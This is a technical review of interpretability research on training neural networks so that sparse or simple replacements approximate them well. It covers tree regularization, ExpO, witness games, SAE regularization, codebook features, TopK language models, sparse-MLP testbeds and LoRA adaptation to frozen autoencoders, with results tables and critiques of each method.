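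The weights and the grid determine exactly one rounded network, but an MLP doesn't determine a single transcoder. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a transcoder to one of their sparse MLPs, with as many features as the MLP has neurons and the same number active, so a perfect copy was possible. The transcoder's normalized error was only 1%, yet the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the nearest one in the transcoder was 0.709 (identical directions would give 1). If refitting the transcoder can produce different features each time, the MLP has no stable target to adapt to, and Nesov's guess that jumps are harmless becomes doubtful.

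A replacement that stays closer to the weights would avoid some of this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only some of an MLP's neurons and multiplies the pruned output by one learned matrix. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the pruned MLP was a bad replacement without this matrix. Adding it brought the KL divergence from the original model's predictions below that of transcoders, although the reconstruction error stayed well above theirs. One matrix is much easier to refit during training than a dictionary of 100,000 features, so this method looks better suited to a QAT-style procedure. The drawback is that the explanation is again in terms of neurons, each of which may mix several meanings.

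The most important difference is that a quantized model only has to perform well, while a transcoder must also be readable. If 2-bit training reorganises the whole network, that doesn't matter as long as test scores hold up. None of these losses measures readability directly, so the sparsity penalty serves as a proxy. It is a decent proxy when the network is frozen, because the transcoder has to describe a computation that formed without regard to the transcoder. Once the network can adapt, training may satisfy the penalty by packing more meaning into each active feature, which would shrink the loss gap while making the features harder to understand. Any such experiment would therefore have to test readability separately, throughout training. The problem is milder if the replacement is something a person can read whatever its contents, such as a decision tree with a dozen branches.

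## Did the idea work with decision trees and linear explanations?

Anyone can follow a small decision tree by answering its questions in order. Between 2017 and about 2020, several groups trained neural networks so that decision trees or linear formulas could approximate them well. These approximations covered a whole network, from input to prediction, rather than one layer. The training made the networks easier to approximate, but the loss of accuracy ranged from nothing to most of the network's advantage over a simple model.

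### Penalizing long trees

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik fitted decision trees post hoc, to networks that were already trained. In *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), Wu, Hughes and colleagues changed the network as well as fitting a tree to it. They reasoned that training can produce many different networks with similar accuracy, and that some of these should be easier to describe than others.

They measured difficulty by *average path length*, the number of questions a tree asks about an input, averaged over the training data. If a tree settles 70% of patients after two questions and the rest after five, its average path length is $0.7 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot 5 = 2.9$. *Tree regularization* adds this number to the training loss:

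$$\min_W \; \sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n,\, \hat{y}(x_n; W)\big) + \lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

Computing $\Omega(W)$ for a network with weights $W$ takes three steps:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to those predictions, and prune branches that don't help on held-out inputs.
3. Count the questions the tree asks about each input and take the average.

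This procedure has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the weights either leaves the tree unchanged or abruptly produces a different one. The straight-through estimator doesn't help, because a path length has no smooth counterpart inside the network that could receive the gradient.

Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *surrogate*, to estimate the path length from all of the first network's weights. The surrogate is differentiable, so its gradient shows how to change the weights to shorten the tree. They trained it on weight vectors from recent training steps, paired with their true path lengths, and refitted it regularly because old pairs became uninformative as the first network changed. Recent steps supplied too few pairs, so Wu and colleagues added random weight vectors and weights from separate training runs without the penalty.

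They tested the method mainly on gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a sequence step by step and carry a vector of hidden units along. One task was to detect stop consonants such as "b" and "g" in recordings of 630 speakers. The others were to predict medical outcomes for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV. They scored accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). These are some of their results for speech:

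| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| GRU with 75 hidden units, no penalty | 0.962 | 69.0 |
| The same, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.929 | 46.7 |
| The same, $\lambda = 500$ | 0.900 | 28.4 |
| The same, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 0.708 | 17.2 |
| GRU with 5 hidden units, no penalty | 0.945 | 49.3 |
| GRU with 1 hidden unit, no penalty | 0.917 | 42.6 |
| Decision tree trained on the true labels | 0.867 | 59.2 |

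The penalty cut the path length by more than half and lowered AUC by 0.06. The penalized network was also more accurate than a tree trained directly on the labels, which needed twice as many questions. But a very small network with no penalty did about as well as the large one with a moderate penalty. On speech, tree regularization helped only at path lengths below about 40 questions, which none of the small networks reached.

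The medical results were just as uneven. For sepsis, the best penalized network with 100 hidden units predicted the need for a ventilator with an AUC of 0.881, and its trees for all five outcomes together asked 61 questions on average. An unpenalized network with five hidden units scored 0.880 with 45 questions, so making the network smaller was the better method. For deaths among HIV patients, by contrast, the five-unit network reached only 0.681. The 100-unit network scored 0.822 without the penalty and 0.817 with it, while the total path length fell from 67 to 50. (Its predictions of some other HIV outcomes got noticeably worse.)

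### Agreement between tree and network

Each tree made the same prediction as its network on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. Wu and colleagues report this agreement only for penalized networks, so the figures don't show how much the penalty helped. High agreement is also easy to reach when an outcome is rare, because two models that nearly always predict "no" will nearly always agree.

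Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, argue that perfect agreement between a network and its tree would be undesirable, because the network would then be no better than the tree. That is a fair point about accuracy, but any accuracy the network gains over its tree comes from cases where the two disagree, and the tree can't explain the network's decisions in those cases.

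Strongly penalizing the network made its trees much more consistent on an artificial task where the experimenters knew the true rule. The trees tested only the relevant inputs. Seven of ten training runs produced trees with exactly the same structure, and the other three were close. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely from run to run. So training for an approximation can make the approximation more stable, which would be valuable for transcoders if their features also change with each refit.

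The trees were also useful to a sepsis specialist, who found it sensible that the ventilator tree used breathing measurements. The tree for deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

### One tree per region

A single small tree may not be able to capture a complicated task. A strong penalty then makes the network too simple and less accurate, while a weak one leaves the tree too large to read. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) kept a single network but divided the inputs into regions that a specialist would recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and fitted a separate tree in each.

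The obvious penalty is the sum of the path lengths over the regions. In practice, training often reduced the sum by giving every input in one region the same prediction, while another region stayed complex. Wu and colleagues therefore penalized only the most complex region:

$$\Omega_{\text{regional}}(W) = \max_r\, \Omega_r(W).$$

This protected the simple regions but made training take about nine times as long. They suspected that training was alternating between two regions, with one growing more complex while the penalty acted on the other. Their final version uses *sparsemax*, a function that spreads the penalty over the few most complex regions and gives the rest no weight. It reached similar solutions at normal speed.

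They compared the versions on an artificial task with five regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length per region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all inputs | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Most complex region only | 92.9% | 8.1 |
| Sparsemax | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The regional penalties had an advantage here because the experimenters built the task from the same five regions. On four public datasets, where the regions came from automatic clustering, the regional versions still did better than a single tree when the trees had to be small. Agreement between trees and network averaged 89%.

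This work also qualified the earlier claim of stability. Wu and colleagues found that even a single surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended at different networks. This was partly because the tree-fitting software made random choices, which gave different path lengths for the same network. Fixing the random seed cut the surrogate's average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. Training the surrogate on mixtures of recent weight vectors also helped.

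### Making linear explanations accurate

A linear formula is even simpler than a tree, but it usually approximates a network well only near a single input. LIME, a popular post hoc method, fits such a formula around the input a user asks about. The formula's coefficients estimate how the prediction would change if each feature changed a little, but these estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

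Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks to improve them. Their measure is *neighbourhood fidelity*. For a network $f$, an explanation $g$ and random points $x'$ from a neighbourhood $N_x$ of the input $x$, it is

$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\big].$$

Despite the name, this is an error, so lower is better. Their method, ExpO, adds an estimate of it to the training loss:

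1. Draw $m$ random points around a training input.
2. Run the network on them to get the outputs $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_m$.
3. Fit a linear formula to these outputs by least squares.
4. Add the average squared error of the fit, times a constant $\gamma$, to the loss.

Least squares has an exact solution, so ExpO doesn't need a surrogate. The gradient is also simple. If $r_j$ is the amount by which the formula misses output $j$, then

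$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat{y}_j}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k} r_k^2\right) = \frac{2}{m}\, r_j, \qquad r_j = \hat{y}_j - g(x'_j).$$

Each output moves towards the fitted formula's prediction in proportion to the gap between them. The formula also changes when the network does, but this adds nothing to the gradient, because a small change to a best fit doesn't alter its error to first order. The same argument applies to a transcoder that already fits its MLP as well as it can, so the MLP can follow the gradient of their mismatch as if the transcoder were fixed.

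With $d$ input features, the fit takes time proportional to $d^3$ and needs more than $d$ points to be informative, since a linear formula can pass exactly through $d$ or fewer. The faster version, ExpO-1D, picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalizes the error of a straight-line fit. It misses interactions between features. For example, ExpO-1D would give $x_1 x_2$ no penalty because the function is a straight line in either feature when the other is fixed, even though no linear formula in both features fits it well.

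Plumb and colleagues tested both ExpO and ExpO-1D on seven regression datasets, scaled so that the quantity to predict had a variance of 1. For house prices, the error of LIME's explanations fell from 0.14 to 0.057 with ExpO and 0.064 with ExpO-1D, while prediction error hardly changed. For the release years of about 515,000 songs, explanation error fell from 0.117 to 0.029, and the predictions improved slightly. The smallest reductions in explanation error were around 25%. On a separate task of predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy was 83.0% without the penalty, 83.4% with ExpO and 82.0% with ExpO-1D.

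These results are good evidence that training can make the approximation closer without reducing the network's prediction accuracy. The comparison slightly favours ExpO, because Plumb and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by prediction accuracy on held-out data. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights had almost no effect on the explanations, so the gain didn't come from generally simplifying the network.

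Plumb and colleagues also ran a user study. Participants had to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and received a new explanation after every change. Six people were excluded because they appeared to click randomly. The remaining 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Twenty-eight found the ExpO explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. The task measured whether people could predict the effect of a small change. It didn't require them to understand how the network arrived at a price, and the interface hid the feature names.

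### Predictors and witnesses

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, describe this kind of training as a cooperative game. One player is the *predictor* $f$, an unrestricted neural network. The others are *witnesses*, simple functions from a chosen family $\mathcal{G}$, such as linear formulas or shallow trees. Each training input $x_i$ has its own witness $\hat{g}_{x_i}$, fitted to the predictor's outputs on a neighbourhood $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ of similar inputs:

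$$\hat{g}_{x_i} = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} d\big(f(z),\, g(z)\big),$$

where $d$ measures disagreement. Training alternates between refitting the witnesses and updating the predictor.

In the *symmetric* game, the predictor's loss includes the average disagreement over every neighbourhood. An input that belongs to ten neighbourhoods then has ten witnesses pulling on its prediction, perhaps in different directions. In the *asymmetric* game, only the input's own witness counts, and the predictor minimises

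$$\sum_i \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f(x_i), \hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

With squared errors and a fully flexible predictor, the asymmetric game settles where

$$f(x_i) = \frac{y_i + \lambda\, \hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The prediction is a weighted average of the true value and the witness's value, and at $\lambda = 1$ it lies halfway between them. A third version sets a hard limit on the disagreement in every neighbourhood.

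Tree regularization lets the tree grow as large as needed and penalizes its size, so it requires a surrogate. Lee and colleagues instead limit the tree's size in advance and penalize disagreement between the tree and the predictor. The tree is fixed while the predictor is updated, so the disagreement has an ordinary gradient. Training a network around transcoders would be more like Lee and colleagues' method, with a fixed number of active features and a penalty on the mismatch.

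The neighbourhoods have to be large enough that the witness can't match every predictor perfectly, which would make the penalty always zero. This takes at least $d + 1$ points for a linear witness in $d$ dimensions, and at least $2^k + 1$ for a tree of depth $k$. Similarly, a transcoder with a very large feature budget would do little to change its MLP.

Lee and colleagues first tested the idea by predicting 12 kinds of toxicity in 7,831 molecules. The predictor was a network operating on the graph of atoms and bonds, and the witnesses were trees that split molecules by whether they contain given chemical substructures. The symmetric game raised the predictor's AUC from 0.815 to 0.826. Agreement with the witnesses, on a similar scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.922 to 0.967 across the test molecules and from 0.735 to 0.759 within the neighbourhoods of similar molecules. The hard limit gave about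 the same agreement but reduced the predictor's AUC to 0.744.

The time-series results were less encouraging. The task was to forecast the vibrations of machine bearings from NASA data, and each witness was a linear formula in the last two measurements. These are the results of the asymmetric game, in hundredths of the data's units:

| Penalty strength | Forecast error | Distance from witness |
|---|---|---|
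| $\lambda = 0$ | 8.14 | 4.20 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 8.06 | 4.18 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 8.31 | 3.43 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 9.28 | 1.13 |
| Plain linear model | 9.83 | 0 |

The weakest penalty improved the forecasts but hardly brought the predictor closer to its witnesses. At $\lambda = 10$ the distance fell by 73%, but the network lost about two-thirds of its advantage over a plain linear model. The same kind of game did better in an earlier test on stock prices, reported in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), where it reduced the distance by a quarter and raised the forecast error by only 0.4%.

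### What carries over to modules inside a network

The main lesson is that different networks often fit the training data equally well, so training is free to pick one that is easier to approximate. Lee and colleagues show this with a handful of artificial data points, where two different families of witnesses led to predictors with clearly different shapes but exactly the same squared error. The bearing results show that this freedom can run out quickly. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it language models have.

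How easy a network is to approximate also depends on the kind of approximation. Plumb and colleagues point out that even a small decision tree is hard to explain with local linear formulas, because its output jumps at every threshold. A network trained to resemble a tree could therefore be hard to explain with LIME. Likewise, a language model trained to be easy to approximate with one kind of sparse module may not be easy to approximate with another.

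These methods produced hardly any evidence about mechanisms that could carry over, because they all compare outputs. A GRU whose predictions match those of a five-question tree may still compute them with 100 hidden units in a way unrelated to those questions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that follows its witnesses isn't necessarily interpretable. The match may also fail on inputs unlike the training data. Replacing every MLP in a language model is a stricter test, since the replacement modules must reproduce many intermediate results as well as the final output, but it doesn't show how each MLP computes its own result.

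The trees and formulas were readable partly because their inputs were quantities people understand, such as a patient's blood oxygen. Nobody would understand a rule about the 412th entry of an activation vector, so a sparse autoencoder or transcoder would first have to find meaningful features to use as inputs.

Finally, most of the networks were tiny. The largest GRU that Wu and colleagues trained had 54,700 weights, and the networks of Plumb and colleagues had at most about a million. Tree regularization in its original form would be infeasible for a language model, because the surrogate takes every weight as an input. With 25 hidden units, the surrogate's first layer alone has 25 times as many weights as the main network. ExpO and the witness games avoid this problem, but they explain one neighbourhood at a time, and a language model would need an enormous number of neighbourhoods.

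## What happens when a language model is trained with sparse modules from the start?

The decision trees and linear formulas approximated small networks from the outside. In a language model, the interpretable module usually sits inside the network, and researchers have trained models around such modules in two ways. One is to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) alongside an ordinary model and add their errors to the model's loss. The model stays dense, and researchers hope that any SAE will fit it more closely afterwards. The other is to make the sparse layer part of the model. This layer doesn't approximate a separate original, so there is no loss gap to measure. The relevant questions are how much worse the model predicts than a dense one and whether people can understand its features.

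### Autoencoders trained beside the model

Lai and Heimersheim, in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, trained a small language model and its SAEs simultaneously, on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lambda_i\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{reconstruct}}}{\|X_i\|} + \mathcal{L}^{(i)}_{\text{sparsity}}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $X_i$ the residual stream at layer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the strength of the penalty there. The text runs through the ordinary network, and the SAEs only receive copies of its activations. But the gradient of their errors also reaches the network's weights, so each layer learns to produce vectors that a few features can describe. Nesov's scheme differs in that the text would run through the replacement modules themselves.

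The formula divides by $\|X_i\|$ to keep training from shrinking the activations instead of making them sparser. If the network halves its activations and the SAE halves its reconstructions, the squared error falls to a quarter, although the SAE still misses the same share of every vector. Shrinking the activations does the network little harm, because each block of GPT-2 rescales its input to a standard size. The division seems to reduce this problem without eliminating it. If the reconstruction loss is the usual squared error, halving the activations still halves the first term, and an ordinary sparsity penalty also falls with the activations. Dividing by the squared norm would make the first term independent of scale.

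The model was a 4-layer version of GPT-2 that uses vectors of 64 numbers and predicts Shakespeare one character at a time. A related project, *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM*, reports that a model with this configuration has 216,000 parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as GPT-2 small. Lai and Heimersheim put an SAE before and after every block and aimed for about 10 active features per character.

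They then set these SAEs aside and trained new ones on the finished model, with a range of sparsity settings, and did the same for models trained without the penalty. Lai explained in a comment that the co-trained SAEs were quite good, but that only new ones could show that the model's own weights had changed. (A reader had asked whether SAEs that grew up with a model might look more interpretable than they are.)

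Averaged over ten independently trained pairs of models and SAEs, the penalty reduced the loss gap at every location when about 50 features were active. It was unreliable only at layer 3, where it usually helped but some runs produced worse features than ordinary training did. Lai and Heimersheim also inserted reconstructions at every layer at once and compared the total rise in loss with the total number of active features. The regularized models also did better on this test, which is encouraging because errors in a stack of modules can compound.

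Models trained with the penalty reached a slightly lower prediction loss than those trained without it. Lai and Heimersheim suspect that the penalty prevented overfitting, since the models were trained on the same small body of text many times. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they overfit less, and the same penalty could worsen their predictions. Lai and Heimersheim also chose strong penalties to make the effect visible, and did not tune them. Even stronger penalties hurt prediction, and the two did not test weaker ones.

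It is also unclear how much there was to gain on such a small model. *Proof of concept debugger* reports that end-to-end SAEs on an unregularized model of the same configuration had a gap below 0.05 at each layer with only about 10 active features. End-to-end SAEs, which leave the network unchanged, had therefore already removed most of the gap.

Lai and Heimersheim acknowledge that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a more interpretable model. They saw no sign that training had packed several meanings into each feature, but they did not measure readability. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger replication. One obstacle is that the SAEs must be trained along with the model, which Lai said adds "quite a bit more" computation.

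### Codes that are either on or off

One earlier attempt to build readability into the model was SoLU, a 2022 activation function that keeps a few neurons in a layer strongly active and the rest weak. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), more neurons ended up with a single readable meaning, but the weak neurons still carried mixtures of features, which a later normalization step could amplify again. The survey concludes that constraints on the whole network may be necessary, such as setting most of its weights to zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A simpler response is to set the weak activations to zero.

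Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, went further and removed the strengths of the active features too. Their *codebook* is a list of learned vectors, called codes. For an activation vector $a$, the layer finds the set $S$ of the $k$ codes that point in the most similar directions, and passes on their plain sum:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the largest } \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}.$$

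The codebooks are applied to the outputs of attention heads or MLPs, before those outputs enter the residual stream. Each code is either on or off, so there are no weak activations that could carry overlooked information.

For language, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models rather than training from scratch. The prediction loss trained both the network and the codes. A second loss pulled the chosen codes towards the activations, but they blocked its gradient from reaching the network because it damaged the model. The network could still adapt through the prediction loss, since its predictions had to pass through the codes. Lai and Heimersheim rely on the gradient that Tamkin and colleagues blocked.

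They also tried freezing the network and training the codes only to reconstruct its activations, and performance was much worse. This is some evidence for replacement-aware training, but the difference could also be due to training the codes without the prediction loss.

A first test used artificial data in which the right features were known. A small transformer had to predict the digits of a random walk through 100 numbered states, each with ten possible successors. With one code active per codebook, some codes identified particular states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. The codes also controlled the output, since replacing one state's codes with another's in all the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. But only 63.7% of the steps in walks this model generated were legal, down from 96.8% without codebooks, even though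 its loss had risen only from 1.179 to 1.269. With 128 active codes, 95.8% of the steps were legal.

The largest language model had 410 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning without codebooks gave a loss of 2.41. With codebooks on the attention heads and eight active codes per head, the loss was 2.74, about the same as an ordinary 160-million-parameter model's (2.72). Codebooks on the MLPs gave losses between 2.57 and 3.03, depending on the version. Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest, but the attention codebooks removed the benefit of using the larger model, which is a substantial drawback.

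Later work also casts some doubt on whether on-or-off features make a model easier to interpret. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) fitted transcoders to an already trained model with 135 million parameters and set every active feature to 1. The average feature became easier to explain, but some features were now active on a large share of tokens, one on more than half, and these had no discernible meaning. In the ordinary transcoders, no feature was active on more than a tenth of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the binary features were slightly harder to explain than the ordinary ones. They suspect that information previously carried by weak activations had moved into the frequent features. Their base model was frozen, so a network that can adapt might behave differently. In either case,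 a score that counts every feature equally would miss this problem.

### A sparse residual stream

*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) makes the model's hidden state sparse, so that it plays the role of an SAE's features and nothing has to be fitted afterwards. Part of the motive was an ambiguity in post hoc SAEs. If an SAE has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, it is hard to tell whether the SAE missed it or the model has no such feature.

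They took the architecture of Meta's Llama models and applied a TopK rule to the output of every layer except the last two. Each sparse layer passes on 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and sets the others to zero. Training starts dense and phases the rule in:

$$y_i = m_i\, f(x_i), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ for the } k \text{ largest entries of } x, \quad m_i = \alpha \text{ for the rest},$$

where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU and $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. The number of protected entries never changes, then, and the unprotected ones fade. Takahashi and colleagues found that this helped training converge considerably.

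The last two layers stay dense because the model predicts text less well when they are sparse. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity on held-out text was 19.40 with every layer sparse, 17.06 with one dense layer at the end and 16.13 with two. A fully dense model reached 14.67.

The largest models had 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and about a billion parameters, and trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages:

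| Model, width 2,048 | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Dense, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58.1% | 32.8% | 31.9% |
| TopK, 24 layers | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 35.1% |

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of a passage. Both are multiple choice, and guessing scores about 25%. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. On both multiple-choice tests, the sparse model's lead over guessing was roughly one-fifth of the dense model's. These accuracies are hard to reconcile with Takahashi and colleagues' description of them as competitive with the dense model's. The sparse model's loss was also 0.22 nats higher than the dense model's, and a dense model with a third of the layers predicted text slightly better than the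 sparse model did.

In the 8-layer model of width 1,024, raising $k$, the number of active entries, from 64 to 512 lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81, still well above the dense model's 14.67. One possible reason is that the rule keeps the entries with the largest values, not the largest absolute values, so it drops strongly negative entries first. Widening the vectors helped far more. With 64 active entries, a width of 2,048 gave a perplexity of 12.32 and a width of 4,096 gave 10.16, better than a dense model of width 2,048. Widening them to 8,192 brought no further improvement.

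The evidence on readability is thinner. Takahashi and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each neuron's activation spreads over the vocabulary. It was 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and about 9.4 in the early layers of the dense model. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 670 tokens, and 9.4 to an even spread over about 12,000. But a neuron that is usually off tends to score lower whatever it represents, so some of the difference comes from the sparsity rule itself. They also tested the neurons' causal effects by steering. Boosting a neuron labelled "number" filled a story with number words, and boosting one labelled "work" produced a muddled passage about engines driving engines. Both neurons plainly affect the subject, though the text stopped making sense.

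A more distinctive benefit is that a feature keeps the same position in the vector across layers and checkpoints. Entry 894, the "work" neuron, responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers during the first thousand steps, but in nearly every layer by the end of training. To follow a concept like this with post hoc SAEs, researchers would have to fit a separate SAE for each layer and checkpoint and then guess which features correspond.

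### Sparse neurons as a known answer

The five-layer Sparse Transformer (Korznikov et al., October 2026) is sparse only in its MLPs. Its attention layers and 256-dimensional residual stream stay dense. The readability of its neurons, described earlier, has been tested more thoroughly than in any of the other models. Its loss was no higher than that of a dense model with an eighth as many MLP neurons.

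That model was one of 35. Korznikov and colleagues varied the MLP's width, as a multiple $M$ of 256, from 1 to 64, and the number of active neurons $K$ from 8 to 64, with a dense version at each width. The final loss roughly followed

$$\mathcal{L}(M, K) = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}.$$

Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1%. An MLP with 8 active neurons instead of 64 therefore has to be about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. That is a modest increase, but many neurons in the widest networks go unused. At $M = 64$ and $K = 8$, nearly 23% of them were practically never active, compared with 3.5% at half the width. These figures also come from models trained on children's stories, which contain less to represent than web text.

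Readable neurons let researchers trace individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues looked for a small set of neurons that would keep at least 95% of that probability with every other MLP neuron set to zero. Eleven neurons were enough, including some for a character's hunger and some that promote verbs. They repeated this for 15 more prompts, and all but one reached the threshold with at most 50 neurons. The median was 12.

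These circuits are sufficient for the prediction, but they aren't always necessary. Three neurons could produce the word "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair. Removing those three left the word with about 90% of its original probability, so the model must have other ways to produce it. The circuits also leave out whatever the attention layers contribute.

The model is mainly useful as a test with a known answer. Each MLP output is by construction a weighted sum of eight neuron vectors, the kind of description an SAE is meant to recover. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the right dictionary size and number of active features. It reconstructed the outputs with a normalized error of 3.8%, yet the average similarity between a true neuron vector and the nearest SAE feature was only 0.465, compared with 0.709 for the transcoder fitted to the same MLP. The transcoder did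 better under every sparsity rule they tried, and no SAE got above 0.47. The transcoder's harder task probably helps, since it has to predict the output from the MLP's input, which rules out some decompositions that would merely reconstruct the output.

This matters for SAE regularization, because Lai and Heimersheim measured success by how well SAEs could reconstruct the model's activations. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, even when the right ones exist and fit perfectly. Their results show that the regularized model is easier to compress into sparse features, which may or may not be the ones it computes with.

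The testbed also shows how mixed neurons can arise. In the distillation experiment described earlier, each sparse neuron's influence was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and sparse neurons that were often active together mapped to overlapping sets of dense neurons. A dense neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of the sparse neurons mixed into it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, against 0.15 for shuffled pairings. Compression had mixed the features in an orderly way, which gives some reason to hope that a good method could separate them.

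### Readability and scale

Lai and Heimersheim's model is more than four thousand times smaller than the largest TopK model, and it is the only one of these models that remains an ordinary dense network. If their penalty worked at scale, a company could train with it, discard the SAEs and run the model as usual. The experiment shows that a very small network can become easier for SAEs to fit without predicting worse, but it provides little evidence about networks that have to use their full capacity.

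Models with built-in sparse modules have been trained at much larger sizes, but the strongest evidence of readability comes from small models. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons predict when they are active, using a model trained on children's stories. Takahashi and colleagues trained on real web text, but performance suffered heavily and they did not run a comparable test. Nobody has yet shown that such training produces a model that is both readable and good at ordinary text.

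The location of the constraint probably explains part of the difference in how much performance suffers. A sparse MLP limits only what one layer can add to the residual stream, whereas a sparse residual stream limits everything the model can carry forward about a token, here to 64 numbers at a time. Sparse MLPs hurt performance less but leave more of the network hard to interpret. In the TopK models, the entropy of the neurons also rose sharply in the two layers that stayed dense, so even there the final steps before a prediction remain as hard to interpret as before.

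Each new constraint of this kind also requires training a new model. A readable model trained from scratch doesn't explain the models people already use. Lai and Heimersheim suggested that fine-tuning an existing network might be better for a model the size of GPT-2 small.

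## Can a model that is already trained be adapted to its replacements?

Most language models that people want to understand already exist, and few research groups could afford to retrain them. Fine-tuning, which briefly continues a finished model's training, takes far less data. Researchers have used it to adapt a language model to an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE), and to simplify parts of the model itself, such as attention and normalization, so that they are easier to describe. The fine-tuned models usually predict about as well as the originals, but their internal computations can differ considerably.

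### Fitting the model to a frozen autoencoder

SAE training normally keeps the model fixed and adjusts the SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead froze trained SAEs and fine-tuned the model to predict better when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activations.

They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common and cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

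$$W' = W + AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n}.$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together make up an *adapter*. Because the rank $r$ is small, the adapter has few weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 64 for it has about 524,000, or 3% as many. Either $A$ or $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at first. The low rank also limits what fine-tuning can do, because $AB$ depends on only $r$ directions of the input.

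Chen and colleagues trained the adapters to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_{\theta + AB,\,\phi}(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's original weights and $\phi$ for the SAE's. Braun and colleagues minimised the same kind of quantity in their end-to-end SAEs, but by changing $\phi$. In both cases the original model is a fixed target, so the two sides of the comparison can't drift together. However, this objective never runs the adapted model without the SAE, so nothing in it directly preserves the model's ability to work on its own.

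### Where the adapters can go

For most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. These SAEs have a *JumpReLU* activation function, which gives every feature its own threshold $t_i$:

$$z_i = u_i \ \text{ if } u_i > t_i, \qquad z_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $u_i$ is the feature's activation before the threshold. The number of active features (L0) can therefore vary from token to token. A penalty kept it low when Google trained the SAEs, but the adapters' objective has no such penalty. If adapters could change the layers before the SAE, training could shrink the KL divergence simply by activating more features.

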